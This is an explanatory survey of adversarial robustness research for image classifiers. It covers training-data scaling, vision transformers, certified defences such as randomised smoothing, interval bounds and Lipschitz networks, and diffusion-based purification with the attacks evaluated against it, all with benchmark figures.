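Changes to the training loss rarely raise clean and robust accuracy together, but additional training data can. The clearest comparison on RobustBench comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), in which Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters) with and without additional images. RobustBench lists the same comparison for CIFAR-100.

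| Dataset | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 60.86% | 30.03% | 30.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69.15% | 36.88% | 32.27% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 8.7 points, and about two thirds of the gain came from lower natural error. On CIFAR-100, the whole gain came from lower natural error, since boundary error rose slightly. The result is consistent with the proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require more examples than accuracy does.

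### Photographs without labels

Paying people to label photographs is expensive, even though the photographs themselves are cheap. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used pseudo-labels instead. As in robust self-training, a standard model labels a larger collection of images, and the robust model trains on these as well.

Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but they do less harm than one might expect because the second term of the TRADES loss does not use the label. Training on a mislabelled photograph can therefore still help the model keep its answer stable. The photographs must resemble the test images, because a standard CIFAR-10 model assigns one of its ten classes to any image, even one of a teapot.

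RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with additional images at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. These figures are roughly 5 and 6 points higher than those of the original TRADES model, which used a somewhat deeper network and no additional images.

### Images from a diffusion model

A developer can also generate the additional images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps and can then turn pure noise into new pictures. If the developer specifies the class of each new picture, that class serves as its label. RobustBench does not count such images as extra data, since the generator can learn from the CIFAR-10 training images alone.

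In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 with 100 million generated images and reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used half as many images from a better generator and reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Boundary error, the gap between clean and robust accuracy, was about 22.6 percentage points in both models, so the newer model gained robustness by classifying more clean images correctly. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, 20 million of the newer images also gave better results than 100 million of the older ones.

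Image quality matters because a model trained on generated images of cats learns any systematic differences between them and real cats, and generating more images won't correct these errors. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of real and generated images after a neural network has processed both. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match.

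Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, directly measured the effect of adding generated images. They varied the share of generated images used to train a vision transformer, and tested it on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate.

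| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

This comparison doesn't show that generated images are better than photographs, because there were 50 million generated images and only 50,000 photographs. The model in the top row trained on each photograph about a thousand times, while the one in the bottom row trained on most of its images once and had little opportunity to memorise them.

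### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how far this approach could go. They trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and mostly 5 million to 100 million generated images. To vary image quality, they ran one generator for 5 to 20 steps per image, which gave FIDs from 35.54 to 1.82, and added two better generators.

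They then fitted a formula for the loss L under attack. With their constants, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and it rises as image quality gets worse. A straight line converts loss to robust accuracy:

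robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

Their best model, which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, has 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million images, drawn with repeats from 300 million distinct generated images and some real ones. With an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are about 0.06, 0.075 and 0.56, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of about 74%. The model's measured accuracy is 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a percentage point higher, so the model did slightly better than predicted.

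Most of the predicted loss is in the floor. Ten times the parameters and ten times the images would need a hundred times the computation and, by this formula, add only about four points. Even with unlimited parameters and images, robust accuracy levels off at a point that depends on the generator:

| FID of the generated images | Highest robust accuracy the formula allows |
|---|---|
| 14.26 | 70% |
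| 6.79 | 76% |
| 1.65 (best generator tested) | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical perfect generator) | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, even with a perfect generator, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. They concluded that progress needs better algorithms and architectures as well as scale.

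The plateau is less certain than the formula implies. The researchers also fitted a more complicated formula, which raises the loss floor for perfect images from 0.48 to 0.52 and lowers the accuracy limit from 90% to about 87%. Both limits depend on the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holding well beyond the models used to fit it. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is a billion times more computation than anyone has used on this problem, and is best read as a sign of impracticality rather than a precise requirement. Every model in the fit was a WideResNet, so a new architecture could change the formula's constants.

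The formula is more dependable within the range of the experiments, where it accurately predicted results for two sets of generated images that the researchers had left out when fitting it. It also implied that earlier developers had used models that were too large and datasets that were too small. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation as the 267-million-parameter network of Wang, Pang and colleagues. The smaller network had 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the larger one. It also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

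### Do the attacked images still match their labels?

A robust accuracy below 100% could mean that the model makes mistakes, or that the attack has turned some images into pictures of something else. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took all 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the originals.

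The people correctly labeled roughly 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 correctly labeled about 44%. If we assume that people would also get the other 7,371 attacked images right, as the attacked model did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

The researchers also used a stricter rule, which counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most participants made the same mistake as the model, for example seeing a dog in an image labeled "horse". The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

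There were plenty of images, but three people are far too few to measure human performance. All three belonged to the research group, knew the dataset and may have known what their colleagues expected to find. They were about 25 points more accurate on the original images but still misclassified roughly one in nine. Nearly a third of their errors on the attacked images can therefore be attributed to small, blurry photographs rather than to the attack.

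The study does show that some changes allowed at 8/255 alter what people see, so the usual assumption that the correct label stays the same is false for part of the test set. The true share could be higher than 7%, because AutoAttack is designed to fool networks, and an attack designed to fool people might succeed on more images. It could also be lower, because other people might recognise some of the 727 images. The close match between the 90% plateau and the 90.46% human score is suggestive, but either number could easily be off by several points.

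Attacks used in training can also make an image no longer match its label. In one of the researchers' examples, ten steps of PGD altered an image of a horse so that it could pass for a dog, but the model still had to learn it as "horse". Such images may explain part of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, but nobody has yet measured how common they are in training.

### Vision transformers on small images

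WideResNets long dominated the CIFAR leaderboards, and modifying them has improved results only slightly. A redesigned WideResNet-70-16 has 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 0.02 and 0.38 points higher than the standard version trained on the same 50 million generated images. Early transformers trained for robustness had high clean accuracy but were less robust than WideResNets. XCiT-L12, from 2022, reached 91.73% clean and 57.58% robust accuracy.

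Wu and colleagues argue that those transformers had too little data. They trained two transformers, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), on the images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated. An epoch here is 50,000 images.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
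| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The model in the last row beats every Pareto-front entry on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard on both measures. If the result holds up, it narrows the gap in clean accuracy to the best standard model from 5.8 points to 3.7. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, 7.2 and 1.4 points above the leaderboard's top model. These results come from the paper's own AutoAttack evaluation, and the paper gives its best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy as 74.97% in one place and 74.94% in another.

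The architecture explains less of the advantage than the title suggests. Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with a TRADES weight of β = 3, while the WideResNet was trained with β = 5. With β = 5, ViT-B/2 reaches 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, barely above the WideResNet, although it has a third of the parameters. The transformer stands out because lowering β does not reduce its robustness. Going from β = 5 to β = 2 raised its clean accuracy by 1.8 points and its robust accuracy by 0.2. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, with no generated images, lowering β always reduced robustness.

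Longer training accounts for most of the remaining gain. Training for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 2.8 points of robust accuracy, while moving from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 added 0.9. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the 10,000-epoch run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors, even though the images are only 32 pixels wide.

### Architecture and pretraining on ImageNet

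On ImageNet, the training recipe can matter as much as the network. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that two changes to the training procedure raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its robust accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62%. The same changes brought Swin-B, another transformer, to 74.36% clean and 38.61% robust accuracy. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) cite another group's Swin-B with 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nearly nine points higher with the same architecture and budget.

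Small changes to a model's design can also help. Most vision transformers begin by cutting the image into separate patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced this step with a few convolutional layers, which process overlapping regions, and found a significant effect on robustness.

None of this closed the gap to standard training. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained their own transformers in the standard way and found that robustness cost about ten points of clean accuracy. The largest improvement came from scale. The billion-parameter model of Wang, Li and colleagues, with 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, beat the previous robustness record by 11.4 points. Full adversarial training on more than a billion images would have been too expensive, so they divided the work into two stages:

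1. The model trains for a long time on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps.
2. It then trains briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks.

In a smaller test on ViT-B/16, halving the image width in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters. Clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0%, and robust accuracy under PGD fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the short second stage, the same model's accuracy dropped to 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust.

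Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues used an existing language network to turn each caption into a list of numbers. They then trained the image model to produce a matching list for the attacked image. The model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks but also kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. A slightly smaller model, ViT-H/14, had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

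Large-scale pretraining without adversarial training seems to help much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4% lower rate. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, were more robust than others trained on far more data. The attacks used masks, random noise, altered objects and style changes, but not the model's gradient, so we can infer little from these results about performance under AutoAttack. The models also differed in many ways besides size and data.

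### When adversarial examples improve clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used attacked images to make models more accurate on clean ones. Their method, AdvProp, trains a network on both kinds of image together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals by their mean and variance within each batch. Attacked images have different means and variances from clean ones, so statistics for a mixed batch fit neither. Both kinds share the rest of the network. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for attacked images.

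The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images and how it changed when Xie and colleagues trained models on both clean and attacked images, with shared or separate normalisation.

| Network | Standard training | Shared normalisation | Separate normalisation (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

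Training has to include clean images. When the researchers trained EfficientNet-B3 on attacked images alone, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Larger networks gained more from AdvProp. The largest EfficientNets gained even without separate normalisation, perhaps because they can handle clean and attacked images with the same layers. ResNets did not gain without it, whatever their size.

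The best attack strength also depends on the network. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a budget of 1/255, and B7 with 4/255 or more. Earlier researchers who found that training on attacked images always lowered accuracy on ImageNet had used weaker networks and budgets of 16/255. *RobustART* (2021) found a similar benefit from very mild adversarial training, at 0.5/255, but only for transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks built from simple fully connected layers), while convolutional networks lost clean accuracy.

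With a five-step attack, each AdvProp update takes seven pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with one in standard training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that performance dropped severely when AdvProp was limited to 15 epochs to save computation, so a fair comparison should give standard training the same computing resources.

Xie and colleagues measured robustness to kinds of difficulty other than attacks, which they did not set out to defend against. On a collection of unaltered but unusually hard photographs, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%, a gain ten times as large as the one on the ordinary test set.

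## Can robustness be proved, and what does the proof cost?

The robust accuracies in the previous sections could all fall if someone found a better attack. A certificate removes this doubt for a single input. It is a proof that the model gives the same answer for every change to that input within a stated budget.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a proof shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. A model that confidently labels a dog as a cat may have a certificate for "cat". Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that a model both labels correctly and can certify. In use, nobody knows the correct label, but a certificate that covers the attacker's whole budget still shows that the model would have given the original image the same answer as the altered one it received.

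Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack fools it on 30 of those, and a certification method finds proofs for 40. Robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. For the remaining 20 correctly labeled images, the attack found no harmful change and the method found no proof. Robust accuracy counts these images as successes and certified accuracy counts them as failures, so the true share is between 40% and 60%.

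A complete verifier would settle all 20, given enough time. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (internal signals). Larger networks therefore need incomplete methods of proof, which take less computation.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues showed how to certify any classifier by adding noise to its inputs. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer the original network would give most often if random Gaussian noise were added to the image again and again. To certify one image, the method works as follows:

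1. Classify 100 copies of the image, each with fresh noise of standard deviation σ, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit pA on the candidate's true vote share, with 99.9% confidence. No other class can then have more than pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is above one half, certify the ℓ2 radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

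R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

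In the proof's worst case, the network with a 90% vote share that is easiest to attack is a linear classifier whose boundary is 0.64 away from the image and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image 0.3 towards that boundary lowers the vote share to 75%, and moving it 0.64 lowers it to one half. Every other network with the same initial share keeps at least as large a share after a change of the same size, so the theorem holds regardless of the network's size or design.

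On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.9/255.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. For each image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over all possible noise, while a real system counts a limited number of votes. An attacker can therefore force the system to abstain by making a change inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly even.

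### Why more noise costs accuracy

The radius grows in proportion to σ if the vote share stays the same, but noise also hides details the network uses. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 in the example gives a radius above 0.64 only if the vote share stays above about 74%. On some images, the correct class loses the vote, which lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this effect, but ImageNet accuracy still fell as the noise increased.

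| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Light noise can't certify a large radius. Even if 100,000 votes all agree, they show only that the true share is above about 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The paper also lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, but the limit for that σ is 1.9, so the entry probably belongs to a higher noise level.

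Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days, and the researchers certified 500. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the system abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%.

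### Removing the noise and varying it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that first removes the noise. Carlini and colleagues (2023) removed it with a single step of a diffusion model, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models can also clean images without a vote, but the resulting predictions have no certificate.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lists this method at 74.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, with σ = 0.5. The corresponding 2019 figures were 57% and 37%. Denoising doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the newer system has a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, while the older one used a ResNet-50.

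Sun and colleagues then varied the noise from image to image, since some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not. A second smoothed network chooses σ for each image from 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method certifies it too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two steps share the 0.1% chance of failure.

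The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The versions with fixed noise are the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues, with no further training.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.25 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
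| Chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

Sun and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.6% at radius 0.5 over the best earlier method with varying noise. This is a gain of 6.1 points in certified accuracy, and clean accuracy is 6.0 points lower. Their method also beats fixed noise of 1.0 at every radius in the table. But fixed noise of 0.5 gives better clean accuracy and better certified accuracy up to radius 1.25, even without fine-tuning. Fixed noise is therefore still the better choice when the attacker is known to be limited to small changes. It is also faster. With 10,000 noisy copies on a newer graphics card, certification took 14.1 seconds per image, compared with 22.6 seconds for varying noise.

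### Interval bounds on two neurons

Smoothing ignores what happens inside the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead follows all the allowed images through the network together, one layer at a time, and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W and constants b. If μ holds the centres of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the outgoing ones are

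μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and acts separately on the two ends of each interval.

In an example network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, one neuron computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the other computes h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each is followed by a ReLU, which changes nothing here because both values stay positive. The answer is correct when the margin, h₁ − h₂ − 0.1, is positive.

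| Quantity | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Margin according to IBP | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| True range of the margin | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05, IBP's lower bound on the margin is positive, so IBP certifies the answer. At ε = 0.1 it can't, although no attack of that size succeeds. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7. No single input can produce both, but IBP ignores this because it bounds each neuron separately. In this example, IBP certifies budgets below 0.075, while the answer is safe for any budget below 0.15.

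A ReLU whose incoming interval includes both negative and positive values loosens the bounds further, because the neuron is off for some allowed images and on for others, and the bounds must cover both cases. The advantage of intervals is that they take little computation. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which uses them to certify models against altered training data, interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic.

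### Training on the bounds

In a deep standard network, the interval bounds loosen from layer to layer until they are too loose to prove robustness. Certified training therefore minimises the worst-case loss that the bounds allow. This verified loss is an upper bound on the loss under the strongest possible attack, whereas the PGD loss used in adversarial training is a lower bound.

Training this way reduces clean accuracy because the width of an interval depends on the absolute size of the weights, so the model has to give up useful weights to keep the intervals narrow. Training also forces the model to change when the bounds are loose but no attack works, as in the example at ε = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues quote a remark that many weights became exactly zero in networks trained with an earlier certified method, which used different bounds.

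RobustBench's small certified network, from 2020, has five layers trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds. It reaches 44.73% clean and 32.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy for the 2019 TRADES model, which has no certificate. The certified network would make fewer mistakes than RobustBench's standard model only if attackers altered more than about 61% of inputs.

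Later methods use the bounds less strictly. SABR runs PGD to find a harmful image and then computes intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the verified loss and the PGD loss. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared these two methods with plain IBP and CROWN-IBP. For each comparison, they ran 300 trials with different training settings and kept the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

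On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy nearly six points above the best published results. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 therefore came from poor tuning of the older methods, though SABR and MTL-IBP were still the best at this budget. At 8/255, all four methods gave similar results, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy came first.

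Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a practice that is usual in the field but that they call problematic. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, every method did worse on the test set. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer images, but published results in this area are probably too high.

Proofs also take a long time for networks trained to make them easy. For the final models at 2/255, a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing the ranking of the best models. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) improves certified accuracy by having the certified model learn from an adversarially trained one, but this too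 adds time to training or verification. The paper leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison with recent work because networks with a limited Lipschitz constant clearly perform best there.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its output can change. If an input moves by a distance d, the vector of class scores moves by at most L × d. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is

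(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The √2 appears because the smallest change that can reverse the answer lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4, a Euclidean distance of about 0.57. The certificate holds with certainty, and it takes almost no extra computation because both scores come from the ordinary forward pass.

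Finding a useful value of L is difficult. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit, but this limit grows quickly with depth. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.2, the product is about 340, and the certified radius is about 340 times smaller than with a product of 1.

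Developers therefore build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They usually use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The training loss rewards a large gap between the top two scores, because a small gap would give valid certificates with tiny radii. Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

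Keeping the matrices orthogonal used to be too slow for large models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by a small rotation, approximates that rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and corrects the accumulated errors once per epoch. It also replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the signals by one position, which leaves distances unchanged. The two-billion-parameter network takes about 18 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier Lipschitz network of 86 million parameters.

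The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy remains. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters has 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. The version with 64 million parameters has 81.5% and 45.9%, and an older Lipschitz network has 71.6% and 49.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower certified accuracy of larger models to robust overfitting, which they reduced by adding images from a diffusion model.

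### Recent certified results

The table compares the two approaches' recent results against ℓ2 attacks. The LipNeXt models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also trained on generated images. The two rows for smoothing with denoising give Sun and colleagues' figures for a classifier without fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues showed that fine-tuning the classifier for smoothing can improve the results significantly, so these rows understate what smoothing can achieve.

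| Model | Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost of each certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 92.7% | 55.8% | One pass |
| Smoothing with denoising, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 10,000 passes, about 14 seconds |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% | One pass |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.42 | 45.5% | 18.0% | One pass |
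| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% | One pass |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | One pass |
| Smoothing with denoising, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 passes |
| Dual smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 74.0% | 48.0% | 10,000 passes, plus the choice of noise |

On CIFAR-10, a certified network now nearly matches the 93.68% clean accuracy of the most robust adversarially trained model, but its certificate covers much weaker attacks. An ℓ2 budget of 0.42 lets an attacker change every value by about two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the leaderboard's ℓ∞ attack allows eight. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows less than one step if every value is changed equally.

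For ImageNet at that budget, smoothing is far ahead on both measures. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so using it in the break-even formula gives an upper limit on the break-even share. Against the best standard model, which has 91.0% clean accuracy, that limit is 24% of inputs for smoothing with denoising and 69% for LipNeXt, assuming the standard model fails on every attacked image.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical systems, and that smoothing is so slow that most researchers have tested it on at most 1,000 images. Both objections are fair, but the first matters less for a system that already misclassifies a quarter of clean images. The delay is more serious, because a camera that has to classify ten images a second can't make 10,000 passes per image in time, though a laboratory that examines a few scans an hour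 could.

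## Can robustness be added without retraining the classifier?

Adversarial training and certified training produce a new network. A developer who already has an accurate classifier may prefer to keep it and build a defence around it. This can preserve most of the clean accuracy, but developers have often overestimated how much robustness these defences provide.

### Cleaning the image first

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which cleans each image before an ordinary classifier sees it. It works in three steps:

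1. Scale the image x down slightly and add random noise, giving √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a is a little below 1.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with the standard network.

The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model rebuilds a plausible image from what is left. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases. But images of cats and dogs also become more alike, so with too much noise the diffusion model may rebuild a cat as a dog. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was 91.03% at one noise setting and fell to 89.02% when they ran the noising process a third longer. RobustBench's standard version of this network scores 94.78%.

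With the longer setting, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 70.64% on 512 images, about five points above the best adversarially trained version of the network in the comparison. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with purified inputs had 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Purification also doesn't have to be trained for a particular attack. Nie and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, which kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks but only 4.8% when the attacker slightly warped the image instead. With DiffPure, accuracy was 70.0% under the ℓ∞ attacks and 55.0% under the warping.

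Purification makes classification much slower. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without it and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. At the setting used for ImageNet, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. Nie and colleagues concede that this rules out real-time use.

### Attacks that go through the purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the whole system, including every denoising step. Calculating it directly requires storing the intermediate results of all these steps, which can exhaust the available memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. But the gradient's accuracy depends on how accurately a numerical solver solves that equation. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, lists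 vanishing or exploding gradients and randomness as further reasons why ordinary attacks failed.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the memory problem more simply, by removing the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it makes the attack much more effective. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint method and 46.84% under PGD with the new gradient.

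Other defences that clean the input fared worse. The table compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier attack replaces the purifier with a crude approximation when it calculates the gradient. DISCO is the only one of the four defences that does not use a diffusion process.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, earlier attack | Robust accuracy, gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
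| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack is a poor test of these defences even with the better gradient. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy against it, almost 17 points more than against PGD with gradients averaged over repeated random runs.

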